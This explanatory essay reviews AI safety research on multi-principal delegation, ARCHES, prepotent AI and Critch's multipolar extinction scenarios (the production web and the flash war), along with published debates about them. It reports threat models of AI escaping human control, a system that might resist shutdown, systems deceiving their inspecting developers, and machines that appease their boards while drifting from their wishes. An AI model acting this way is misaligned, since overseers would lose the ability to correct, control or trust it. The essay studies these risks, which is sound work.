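Work on assistance games has since moved to much larger problems. Earlier experiments typically had about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, which is closer to the variety of things people want from an assistant. But its game has one human and one assistant, so it does not address conflicts between principals.

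Those conflicts now affect language models, which companies train on many people's choices between pairs of responses. The usual methods treat these choices as if they came from a single set of preferences. In 2025, Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang analysed the consequences in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, using the same kind of ratio as Fickinger and colleagues. They define distortion as the highest average utility a model could give its users divided by the average utility it actually gives them, in the worst case.

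They proved that the standard methods can have about twice the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, even under favourable conditions. The gap can be far larger when training also keeps the model close to its original behaviour, as it usually does. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum distortion. It looks for a model whose responses people would choose at least half the time over those of any competing model.

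The analysis gives each user a separate utility for every response, but it doesn't represent users' beliefs about the world. A user's choice between two responses often depends on both utilities and beliefs. If Mongin's villagers compared two answers about the bridge, both groups would choose the one that recommended building it, and the training data would record only that they agreed. A model trained on those choices could not use later evidence about traffic across the bridge to tell which group had been right, or to adjust the groups' priority weights as Critch's rule requires.

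## 2020: delegation from many people to many AI systems

Critch's 2017 rule and the later assistance games had several principals but only one machine. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) asked what happens when there are also many machines. They described how each of 29 technical research directions could help or harm existential safety, which means preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction. They did not rank the directions or argue that extinction was likely.

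### Four kinds of delegation

Critch and Krueger describe the relationship between people and AI systems as delegation, and classify it by the number of principals and the number of systems. The name of each type gives the number of principals first.

| Kind | Who delegates to what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One principal to one AI system | A person with a household robot |
| Single/multi | One principal to several AI systems | A company with a fleet of delivery robots |
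| Multi/single | Several principals to one AI system | Alice and Bob with their cake-dividing robot |
| Multi/multi | Several principals to several AI systems | Passengers in self-driving cars that share a road |

An institution counts as a single principal if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. AI systems count as separate if each exchanges far more information internally than with the others. By this classification, Tennenholtz's two programmers, who submit programs to play against each other, are doing multi/multi delegation.

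Critch and Krueger preferred the word "delegation" to "alignment" because it is easier to extend to larger groups. "Aligned" has a fairly clear meaning for one system and one person. When several systems serve several people, it could mean that each system serves its own principal or that the systems together produce a good result for everyone. Two programs that always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma may each serve their own principal faithfully, but both principals would prefer mutual cooperation.

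Delegation depends on three human abilities. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is conveying what the system should do. Control is keeping or regaining command of the situation when comprehension and instruction fail, for example by shutting the system down. Similarly, a chief executive needs to understand what an employee can do, explain the task, and be able to revoke their access to the building if things go wrong.

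### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger call AI prepotent if its deployment would meet two conditions:

- It would transform the human habitat at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- Humans could not stop or reverse the transformation, even if they all agreed that they should.

People might still be able to influence the direction of the change, but that would not count as stopping it. "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)" (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, describes prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and likely to come first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. A prepotent system might need only one exceptional ability, such as copying itself faster than people can respond or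 persuading nations to hand over their resources. Similarly, a virus can kill an animal without being smarter than it, because the virus only has to overcome the immune system.

The definition also covers groups of machines, since an "AI system" can be any collection of automated decision-making units, whether they cooperate or compete. In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, one group runs a powerful system that develops machine-learning software but lacks a key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability, and the first group's system finds it and becomes prepotent. Neither group built a prepotent system alone, and nobody checked whether people could survive the combination.

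In a larger example, companies that run without people also take over mining, oil drilling and forestry, so they can supply one another and expand without human workers or customers. People would then have nothing to trade for the companies' restraint. The machine economy as a whole could be prepotent even if no single company was, and nobody would have decided to deploy it. Critch developed this idea into the "production web" in 2021.

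Critch and Krueger argue that prepotent AI would probably be fatal unless people took great care to make it safe. Humans need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complex food, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would therefore harm people first. The argument is strongest for a system chosen at random, much as a randomly chosen planet would probably be uninhabitable. Developers don't choose systems at random, so the actual risk, which Critch and Krueger did not try to estimate, depends on how much developers coordinate and how well they understand safety.

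### Why one principal and one system soon become many

Much of the technical research on catastrophic risks from AI had concentrated on single/single delegation. Critch and Krueger agreed that this was the first problem to solve, but argued that even once it was solved, the world would not have just one principal and one system for long. They called this claim the multiplicity thesis.

Outsiders would want to own a powerful system or share control of it. Its creators might also disagree about how to use it, especially if they had never expected to succeed and so had not settled the question in advance. The number of systems would grow because the creators could make money by selling copies and other research groups would try to reproduce the system.

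Progress on single/single delegation can therefore harm society even though it gives researchers a better basis for studying larger groups. If companies release many systems that each serve their own user well, those systems begin to interact before anyone understands the effects. People usually learn from premature releases and correct them, but they could not do so if a release caused extinction.

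Whether this calls for technical work in advance depends on how well people would coordinate without it. Critch and Krueger set out an optimistic and a pessimistic view. For the optimistic view, they cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Countries signed it in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They also cite the Internet Engineering Task Force, which agrees on the internet's technical standards without a formal hierarchy.

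For the pessimistic view, they cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which resulted from competing investors using trading algorithms. AI could let algorithms interact in many more areas of life, with larger and less predictable effects. They also cite the First World War, in which generals used old tactics against machine guns and mustard gas. Finally, they ask what would happen if half of humanity could suddenly think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly, but pollution and attempts to seize power might also increase rapidly.

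The examples differ mainly in how much time people had. Governments had years to negotiate over the ozone layer, whereas the flash crash happened within a day. The internet standards are also an easy case, because everyone gains from using the same protocol and nobody gains much by breaking away. Competing AI developers may be closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma. Critch and Krueger made the value judgement that it is wise to find solutions for multi/multi delegation before an unstable world needs them, but they did not predict which view would prove right.

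### Research directions for several principals

The last nine of the 29 directions concern several principals.

| Direction | Kind | Ability | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21. Privacy for operating committees | Multi/single | Comprehension | Let overseers discuss a system without it using what they say |
| 22. Modelling human committee deliberation | Multi/single | Instruction | Predict what a committee would decide after a longer discussion |
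| 23. Moderating human belief disagreements | Multi/single | Instruction | Help principals settle disputes about facts |
| 24. Resolving planning disagreements | Multi/single | Instruction | Find plans that principals accept while they still disagree |
| 25. Shareable execution control | Multi/single | Control | Give each principal control over some part of how a system runs |
| 26. Capacity oversight criteria | Multi/multi | Comprehension | Identify what a group would need to build prepotent AI, so that outsiders know when to inspect it |
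| 27. Social contract learning | Multi/multi | Instruction | Teach systems to respect the norms of the society around them |
| 28. Reimplementation security | Multi/multi | Control | Prevent individual principals from modifying systems in dangerous ways |
| 29. Human-compatible equilibria | Multi/multi | Control | Find roles in which nobody gains by replacing a person with a machine |

Some of these aims conflict. A committee member who suspects that a system is dangerous may be afraid to propose shutting it down if it could find out and resist. Direction 21 would keep the committee's discussions private, but direction 22 would have the system predict them. Critch and Krueger acknowledge the conflict and suggest that achieving both aims may be an important problem in its own right.

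Like Critch's 2017 paper, the multi/single directions are meant to make sharing a system more attractive than racing to build a rival one. They are also meant to discourage reckless decisions. A group might accept some danger to the public to advance its own political goals, but a second group that shares control would face the danger without wanting those goals. Critch and Krueger warn that joint control can also blur responsibility, encourage groupthink or help companies collude.

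#### Plans for people who still disagree

Direction 23 is about bringing the principals' beliefs closer together. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson extended Aumann's theorem by showing that ideal reasoners with the same prior can come within a margin ε of each other by exchanging roughly 1/ε² bits, or about 100 bits for a margin of 0.1. Hellman showed that when people's priors differ, there is a limit to how far apart their final beliefs can be, though they may still disagree.

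Direction 24 addresses the disagreements that remain. It reuses Critch and Russell's result on Pareto-optimal policies. Critch and Krueger add that people need a reason to be honest about their disagreements. Their example is a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which is designed so that bidders don't regret stating what an item is worth to them. Principals might also tell the AI system things in confidence that they would not tell one another.

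Critch and Krueger suggest that principals may need reassurance that nobody will exploit the misconceptions they reveal. The 2017 rule does not provide this, because a principal who reports a mistaken belief loses influence when events contradict it. They also worry that if a machine can always find a plan that everyone accepts, people will have less reason to find out who is right.

#### Control while the system runs

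Direction 25 would let principals intervene after a system starts running, a possibility the 2017 theorem leaves out. The simplest example is a program that runs only after several people enter their passwords. Cryptography also lets several parties compute something together without showing each other their data. Critch and Krueger think some principals would not want to rely on cryptography alone, and suggest dividing a trained system into physically separate parts. They also imagine two institutions giving each other some control over their use of a dangerous technology.

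A right to stop the system reassures principals, but it makes the bets in a Pareto-optimal policy hard to enforce. Suppose Bob can shut down the robot he shares with Alice. After a long run of red cakes, Alice gets nearly everything and Bob has little to lose by stopping the robot, so he can demand a larger share in exchange for letting it run. If both principals have this power, the robot can carry out only those bets whose losers would still prefer to keep it running. Critch and Krueger also warn that someone could use the threat of a shutdown to harm a society that had come to depend on the system.

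#### Equilibria in which people are not replaced

Direction 29 returns to open-source games. Critch and Krueger begin with a business owner who writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire firms that specialise in search rankings, so she hires one to design her blog, then to write the headlines, and finally every post. She hands over each part of the job voluntarily because she gains by doing so.

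Critch and Krueger list three reasons why a machine might replace a person in this way: people may be too slow, may make worse decisions, and can't show others the contents of their minds. The last reason matters because a machine can offer its code as evidence that it will cooperate. They fear that people could be shut out of a highly cooperative machine economy because human trustworthiness is so hard to prove mathematically.

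Their proposed solution is to write a program that stands in for the person. A human-compatible equilibrium has three parts: a human H, a program P that models how H makes decisions, and an AI system Q. It must meet two conditions:

- P and Q form a program equilibrium.
- P's behaviour towards Q is an excellent prediction of H's behaviour towards Q.

Program equilibrium is useful here because it concerns the replacement of a whole player, which is the threat that people face.

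Critch and Krueger propose programs that use the reasoning behind Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem to keep P and Q from simulating each other endlessly. They also propose using models from cognitive science in place of people in early experiments.

The definition depends heavily on how accurate P is. Suppose P and Q both behave like FairBotₖ in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Q finds a proof that P cooperates, so Q cooperates too. But H is the one who plays, and the proof is only about P. If H defects, H gets 3 and Q gets 0, so Q loses FairBot's protection against exploitation. If H cooperates with probability *p*, Q expects 2*p*. When *p* is below ½, that is less than the 1 Q would get from mutual defection. P must also predict what people do once they know that Q is judging them by a model.

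Trust is only one of the three problems. Even if P were perfect, an employer would have a reason to replace the person with a machine that cooperated equally reliably and cost slightly less, and the equilibrium would fail. The simplest guarantee that Critch and Krueger mention is a game that rewards a player only for passing a test of being human, and they ask whether there are others.

Critch and Krueger warn that research on directions 12 and 29 could also backfire by helping machines cooperate with each other before anyone has found equally good ways to include people. Direction 12 studies what happens when people and AI systems can partly see into each other, for example whether a system could learn to deceive the developers who inspect it.

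### Changes from MIRI's 2014 agenda

Critch and Krueger compared their work with five earlier research agendas, including *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, which Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote at MIRI in 2014. That agenda covered how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes.

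ARCHES started from prepotence rather than superintelligence. Critch and Krueger thought Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would be unstoppable seemed to assume that it would act roughly like a rational agent, and they wanted to avoid such unnecessary assumptions. They also tried not to rely on the idea of an agent with beliefs and desires, and instead classified AI systems by their effects on the world. This makes it possible to discuss a dangerous machine economy without deciding whether it has desires.

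They also dropped the assumption of a single principal. By their account, the MIRI agenda and three of the other four agendas did not directly address systems that serve several principals. The MIRI agenda also did not cover the modelling of human thought, which direction 29 would need to build P.

Critch and Krueger still used the theory of agents for particular problems. Program equilibrium assumes players with definite payoffs, and direction 24 assumes principals with utilities and probabilities. Critch and Krueger now made these assumptions only within individual research directions, not in their general account of the danger.

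### Critch's ranking of research areas

ARCHES did not rank its directions, but Critch soon published his opinions about which existing fields were worth joining. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020), published on 19 November 2020, gave ten fields three scores out of 10, which he called entirely subjective. The "helpful" score accounts for both harmful and good uses of the research. The "educational" score measures how much researchers who care about existential safety would learn by studying the field. The "neglect" score measures how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thought was needed.

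| Field | Helpful | Educational | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
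| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Preference learning, which teaches machines what people want, scored only 1 for helpfulness because Critch expected companies to use it mainly to sell products and advertising. He made the same criticism of alignment research in general, arguing that it would make powerful systems easier to release and so leave less time to negotiate treaties about their use. He knew this view would be unpopular on the Alignment Forum, where he posted it. He recalled predicting in 2011 that deep learning would take off and create a need for alignment work, which AI researchers at the time considered premature. He now had a similar worry about what would follow from progress in alignment.

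Agent foundations, the field that includes Critch's own work on Löb's theorem, had the highest educational score because it questions the assumptions behind other approaches. It scored 3 for helpfulness because a better understanding of decisions could also help companies manipulate people. Interpretability, which aims to make a system's reasoning understandable to people, scored 8. Critch thought its most important use might be to help rival institutions and nations cooperate, and he cited his theorem as part of the evidence that transparency makes cooperation easier.

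Some arithmetic shows why he wanted better foundations. Suppose that the world performs a million operations of some kind, such as handing a task to an AI system or letting one system upgrade another. To be even 55% sure that none of them causes a catastrophe, one must be about 99.99994% sure of each, because 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55. Harm that accumulates, such as pollution, sets a similar limit. If the total must stay below 100 units, each operation can add only 0.0001 on average. (Critch's post gives 0.00001, which is a slip.)

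The first calculation matters most when the operations can fail independently. If they all used copies of a system that was either always safe or never safe, being 55% sure that the system was safe would be enough. But as Critch points out, a system that was safe the first thousand times may not remain safe when conditions change.

#### Governance demands

Critch based the high scores largely on what he called governance demands, social and political pressure for AI to have or avoid certain effects on society. A company can resist such a demand by claiming that nobody knows how to meet it, which is easier to claim when the methods are ten years away than when they are one year away. Researchers can therefore help by anticipating demands and publishing methods that meet them, as long as they don't exaggerate how well the methods work. Critch considered this the most important thing a computer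 scientist could do for existential safety.

Critch gave computational social choice, which studies algorithms for group decisions, a score of 7 because he expected its methods to be needed after alignment succeeded. He thought companies would sell aligned systems widely, and society would become too fast and complicated for people to monitor. Algorithms would then have to hold other algorithms to account under rules that people broadly accepted. Critch did not want to leave future AI systems to devise those rules, because people who didn't understand the subject could not check the answers.

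Accountability scored 8 because Critch hoped that researchers who grew uncomfortable with unaccountable software would also become uncomfortable with unaccountable companies. He compared AI companies with drug companies, which need permission to make synthetic viruses and must follow standard safety procedures and let outsiders inspect their work. In 2020, no comparable rules covered dangerous algorithms companies developed in private.

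Koen Holtman, a commenter who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, objected that such rules were not held back by a lack of technology. He argued that medical companies already had to document their development process and let regulators audit it, and that governments could require the same of AI companies without any new research. The objection is a good one for rules about how a company works, but weaker for rules about what a system does, since a regulator can't enforce fairness, for example, if nobody can measure it.

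#### The forecasts in 2026

Critch's forecast for preference learning looks right so far. He expected commercial demand to end its neglect, and companies now train language models on many people's choices between responses. He expected agent foundations to remain badly neglected, with its neglect score falling only from 8 to 7, and estimated that about half of the world's progress in it came from MIRI. Even that small fall may prove optimistic, because MIRI's Agent Foundations team left in 2024. Research in computational social choice has begun to deal with current systems, as in the 2025 analysis of how language models combine conflicting preferences. This is consistent with the small improvement he predicted.

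### The dispute over alignment research

Paul Christiano, who had helped write the 2014 paper on FairBot, questioned Critch's assumption that better research mainly leads companies to release AI systems sooner. The assumption is correct if companies release a system as soon as it reaches a fixed level of reliability. But if they release it when its reliability and speed together reach some threshold, more reliable methods would lead to slower but more reliable systems, which could make society safer. Critch replied in 2021 that reliability matters so much in release decisions that one can roughly treat it as the only factor.

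Christiano also restated the usual case for alignment research. Highly capable systems might try to do things nobody wants, and developers could prevent this if they could control what their systems try to do. He didn't see why a group of principals would need a separate solution. Firms and governments could use aligned systems just as individuals do, and systems representing different people could deal with each other through markets and democracies. He agreed that institutions needed improvement, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to improve them.

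In reply, Critch argued that giving everyone more power to pursue their own goals does not automatically make society healthier. A system also has to fit into society, so people other than its user must be able to see that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise they may fight over what it does. Critch thought this was necessary to bring existential risk below about 3% or 1%. He now considered the largest source of risk to be problems other than misalignment between individual systems and their users or creators.

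Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, accepted the aim of meeting governance demands but disagreed about which research would help. He expected most demands to be vague requests for a system to have some property, such as fairness. Developers would first have to find out which behaviour people consider fair, then train the system to behave that way, and finally make sure it keeps doing so in unfamiliar conditions. The second step is very close to preference learning and the third is robustness, so Shah's plan relied on the two fields that Critch had scored lowest.

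Critch did not answer Shah's objection in the discussion, and it seems largely right, since research can help meet a governance demand even if companies would have paid for it anyway. Critch could still reply that an extra researcher would add little to a field that companies already fund. Shah put the risk of existential catastrophe from failures of intent alignment (getting a system to try to do what its principal wants) at 10% if no one made special efforts to prevent it, and was much more optimistic than Critch that existing forms of governance would cope with the remaining risks.

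Vanessa Kosoy, the MIRI research associate, separated the alignment of one system with one user from the alignment of all systems with society. If both fall behind AI's growing capabilities, the future contains almost nothing that people value. If only alignment with society falls behind, a small group may take absolute power, or rival groups may go to war. Which problem deserves more work depends on how hard each is, how quickly people would solve it anyway, whether one must be solved before the other, and how bad rule by a small group would be for everyone else. Critch had not convinced Kosoy that alignment with society should come first.

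Christiano asked Kosoy why a group that had gained absolute power would use methods for sharing it. He suspected that Critch was more worried about outcomes in which nobody gets what they want. Critch's reply to Kosoy supported this reading. He referred her to a new essay with stories of extinction caused by interactions among many systems, and said that such processes accounted for most of the extinction risk he expected from advanced AI.

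## 2021: extinction scenarios in which no single AI system is at fault

The essay that Critch recommended to Kosoy was *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He posted it on 31 March 2021, with input from Thomas Krendl Gilbert on its central concept. Four months earlier, he had favoured work on many principals and many systems in his ranking of research areas, but he had not described how their interactions could cause extinction. The essay tells several stories of "multipolar" failure, in which several AI-enabled powers exist side by side, rather than "unipolar" failure, in which one takes over. Humanity dies out in all of Critch's stories, but no single person, company or AI system is the main cause.

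### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

A robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) is a multi-agent process that tends to run its course regardless of which agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can be at the front at different times, and whoever is there chooses the route for the rest.

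Critch suspected that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company might not stop some processes that could lead to extinction, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all AI systems and companies operate. Similarly, someone who wants to keep one friend away from a restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade that friend to leave the group.

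Gilbert, who commented on the essay as tkgilbert, thought that in the settings he had in mind, roles such as producer and consumer explain the important decisions better than facts about particular agents do. To understand why a market went wrong, one would ask whether it had monopolies or unions, where regulation applied, and whether companies had captured their regulators. He thought multipolar failure was most likely to come about through particular kinds of market failure, which might call for new legal grounds for antitrust action against AI companies.

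### The production web

Critch's main story is about companies that gradually stop needing people. In the first version, it goes as follows:

1. AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Technology companies use it to build management assistants, which analyse a company's cash flows and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff for them.
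2. Companies in nearly every industry adopt the software, because those that don't fall behind.
3. The most automated companies negotiate faster and trade more and more with each other. They include suppliers of materials, builders, utilities and new factories whose robots can make almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can operate without outside companies.
4. One of these companies develops an engineering assistant, which can also upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most companies in the web. The workers get generous retirement packages.
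5. Each company now roughly maximises production in its own industry, and people can buy a wealth of goods at very low prices. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail they relied on.
6. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts offer little help, because antitrust policy looks for harm to consumers and consumers are getting cheap goods.
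7. People eventually realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the facilities are well defended and supply people's basic needs, so nobody can stop them. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Critch then retold the story with different agents taking different steps.

| Version | What companies automate first | How people lose oversight |
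|---|---|---|
| Management first | Managers' jobs, then engineers' | Companies leave the banks for digital currencies |
| Engineering first | Engineers' jobs, then managers' | Companies leave the banks for digital currencies |
| Banks adapt | Managers' jobs, then engineers' | Some banks automate to keep up, and countries compete to offer looser rules |
| Fast autonomous organisations | Bargaining between companies | The new economy spreads within months, before governments can coordinate |

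Governments put up the most resistance in the third version. They require the companies and their banks to report how they spend money and how the spending will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and those countries' economies boom. Stricter countries have to relax their rules too or lose significance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

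The fourth version takes little more than a year. A fictional company called CoinMart wants people to use its new digital currency, so it releases free software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which arrange deals between businesses and take a share of the profits. Five DAOs exist on day 30, and dozens by day 60. Some start anonymous news sites and leak true information that makes companies more willing to deal with them. By day 150, DAOs do business with almost every major company.

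One DAO then builds free houses, and homeowners who might object to falling prices receive cars and yachts. In the second year, three DAOs start covering the Earth with factories, each of which builds five more a day until its resources run out. Without that limit, one factory would become more than 60 million in ten days (6¹⁰). The three DAOs avoid a war by dividing the planet, and people die out for the same reasons as in the slower versions.

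In all four versions, competition to produce more leads companies to automate, and people lose control and then the means to live. The outcome is the same whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether companies abandon the banks or the banks automate themselves. Critch argues that one can foresee the overall direction without knowing these details.

But Critch chose what to change between the four stories, so the fact that they end the same way doesn't show that the ending is hard to avoid. A better test is to add something that might stop the process and ask whether it would continue anyway. The version with looser national rules comes closest, since governments respond but competition between countries defeats their efforts. A later reviewer had everyone they mentored study the essay but doubted an assumption behind almost all the scenarios, that much of the economy always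 makes the most efficient change. Large companies can remain inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation.

### The flash war

The second kind of story is much shorter. Two countries each develop AI to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, both systems automatically retaliate with everything they have if they detect an attack. One malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In the other version, people watch the systems' output under public orders to retaliate in the same way. A malfunction misinforms one team, and the resulting war also kills everyone.

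A machine makes the fatal decision in one case and a person in the other, but both countries rely on deterring one major threat with another. One could also call the war an accident, and Critch agreed that more reliable detectors would make it less likely, but he thought the lack of trust and of any way to de-escalate was just as much a cause.

To see how the two causes combine, suppose each country's system has a 1% chance per year of a false alarm that starts the war, independently of the other system and of earlier years. Over 50 years, the chance of war is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Halving the error rate reduces it to about 39%. If the countries also agreed on a way to check alarms that caught nine out of ten false ones, the chance of war would fall to about 5%.

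Tennenholtz's program equilibria also rely on threats of punishment, but his programs read each other's text without error. The countries in the flash war rely on detectors that can fail, and a failure is disastrous even if the threat is a perfect deterrent.

Critch also imagined a slow world war in which both sides reluctantly build more and more lethal robots until nobody is left. He thought this less likely to cause extinction than a flash war, because there would be more opportunities to make peace.

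### The control loop and two kinds of intervention

Critch attributed the robustness of these processes to control loops. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating when an open window cools the room, which returns the temperature to its setting. Competition has a similar effect in the production web. A company that keeps its human managers loses business to automated rivals, and the economy as a whole continues to automate.

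There are then two ways to explain the extinction. One can attribute it to the combined behaviour of many agents, each of which played a significant part. One can also attribute it to competitive pressure, which produced processes that gradually excluded people. Critch considered these explanations compatible, much as chemistry and biology can both describe the human body, but they suggest different interventions:

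- **Changing the agents.** Developers could make sure that every AI system has a strong enough preference against the marginalisation and extinction of humanity.
- **Changing the process.** Governments and companies could reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways of dealing with each other.

Critch called both valuable and arguably necessary. He admitted that more work was needed to determine what level of pressure is tolerable in a given industry, and what would convince the people involved that a new arrangement was more cooperative. He also pointed out that some RAAPs are beneficial. He endorsed a proposal to have private regulators compete to find good ways to control AI risks, so that regulation could keep pace with technology.

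The blogger Scott Alexander had already described a similar path to extinction in 2016, an "ascended economy" of companies that trade without people and gradually disregard human values. Critch complained that such ideas came mostly from the humanities and social sciences, and that few technical researchers who worried about extinction studied them. He wanted more of those researchers to learn from multi-agent reinforcement learning, which studies how groups of learning systems form alliances or exhaust shared resources.

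### Would aligned companies behave this way?

Kosoy and Christiano replied that the production web looked like an ordinary failure of intent alignment. Christiano asked why a company would maximise production if its AI systems were trying to benefit its shareholders. An aligned company would also automate and trade with other automated companies, but it would eventually use its wealth for its owners. If food and oxygen became scarce, it would try as hard to secure them as other companies tried to secure electricity.

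Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can reduce it. He imagined an automated chief executive that meets regularly with its board to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the machine to hold fewer. The machine may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none can arrange an agreement to stop. Critch mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as one obstacle.

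Christiano called such a machine a central example of misalignment. If it keeps the board satisfied from day to day while moving further from what the board really wants, it has the fault that alignment research aims to prevent. An aligned chief executive would explain the danger to the board and ask for help avoiding it, since the outcome would be terrible for the company's owners too.

Another commenter suggested that the two men disagreed about how hard the checks would be. If a small team could realign the machine in a couple of days, it would be reasonable to call the machine slightly misaligned and blame competition for the missing checks. If the checks took a large part of the effort that went into training, the machine was badly misaligned from the start.

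Christiano's argument about the end of the story is stronger than Critch's. The boards gave up their meetings, but no board told its machine to use up the air. A machine that was trying to do what its board wanted would know, even without a meeting, that the board members wanted to breathe. Critch's example works better as an explanation of how companies come to run machines they no longer check. If a machine has a hidden fault, competition makes its owners less likely to find it in time.

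### The cost of supporting people

Competition could still push out human values if companies that served people fell far behind those that only reinvested. Christiano argued that this would happen too slowly to matter, because keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a small part of a fast-growing economy's output. In his example, the average person saves 99% of their income and one person saves 95%. He estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

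Christiano didn't give a model, and a simple one produces a smaller loss, which strengthens his case. Suppose everyone earns the same rate of return on their wealth, has no other income and continuously reinvests a fixed fraction of it. Each person's wealth then grows at a rate proportional to the fraction they save. When the economy has grown by a factor of *G*, the 95% saver's share has been multiplied by *G* to the power of (0.95/0.99 − 1), or about *G* to the power of −0.04. For *G* = 10,000, the share falls by about 31%. It would fall by half only after the economy had grown about 28 million-fold.

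The result depends on how much people consume. In the same model, someone who saves only 50% ends up with about 1% of their original share. They would still be about 100 times richer than at the start, but only if the far richer savers respected their property. Christiano recognised this. He thought competition would most obviously do harm through insecure property rights, a race for resources in space, or war between groups with different savings rates. He wanted to discuss the treaties that people, or aligned machines acting for them, would make to prevent such wars. He also noted that taxes usually transfer far more from high savers to low savers than the high savers would gain by reinvesting.

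Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run. He worried about the early years, when systems that ignored human values might gain an advantage before anyone agreed to stop them. He asked Christiano to imagine two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture develops that cares more about efficiency. The change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it. The subculture makes A more productive, until A starts to threaten B. By then A's leaders have little power over the subculture, and B lets a similar one develop to keep up. Together, these small steps transfer power to people who don't mind if humanity disappears.

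In this version, the machines serve the members of the subculture faithfully. Christiano asked why the subculture would win, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest to have more influence later. Critch replied that the easiest way for them to gain influence would often be to copy the subculture or invest in it. Christiano pointed out that this explains why an advantage would grow, but not where it came from.

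#### The advantage of uniform values

To explain the original advantage, Critch drew on an argument by Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk. Dai had suggested that groups whose members share the same values may outcompete groups with mixed values because they coordinate more easily, and that AI may make this more important. For example, two monopolies with the same goal could supply each other at cost instead of charging as much as they could. Critch thought that systems devoted to production or power would have this advantage because those goals are simple to state. Human values are harder to express, and people who hold different versions of them have to bargain.

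Christiano objected that the companies in the production web don't share a goal. They compete for profit and influence, and a company that gave up profit to help the others would lose ground. He asked how the American and Chinese makers of the same product would coordinate better than the two countries could. An American company that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them, and selling them would also benefit the United States.

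Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. They could, but so could two companies that served their shareholders well. Dai's argument requires systems whose goal is total production, whoever produces it. Critch's companies each maximise production in their own industry, so they no more share a goal than two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma who each want a high payoff for themselves. His story would need a further step in which the companies' goals merged.

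### Warnings to a few governments

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies how advanced AI could affect economies and national security, thought the scenarios underestimated governments. He argued that a few powers, mainly China and the United States with its allies, controlled much of the world economy and even more of the AI and computing industries. They already regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons far less serious than extinction, and they had avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons.

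Shulman argued that if intent alignment worked well enough that AI advisers didn't lie about a coming catastrophe, they would tell these governments that unregulated AI or open conflict would kill everyone, including the leaders. Within each country, advisers would help officials find and suppress any AI company's attempt to overthrow the government. Internationally, the governments involved would be few enough to reach a bargain and powerful enough to sacrifice a lot and still remain ahead of smaller rivals. He added that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could prevent it.

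Critch's two cultures are partly a reply to Shulman, because the drift there never becomes alarming enough to bring the leaders together. But this describes officials who wait for a visible crisis better than it describes officials with good forecasters. An adviser able to add up many small changes could report the total before it became dangerous, though leaders might not act on the report. Shulman expected them to be as motivated as they are to avoid nuclear war, not just as motivated as they are to limit climate change. For most of its course, however, the production web is more like climate change, because its benefits are large and immediate and its harm comes later.

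Critch asked Shulman how confident he was and gave his own odds. Critch saw at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control over their technology until humanity died out against its will. He put the chance of a unipolar takeover at about 3% at most. Both estimates were significantly lower than they would have been three years earlier, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss harmful outcomes and governments were putting more pressure on the technology industry.

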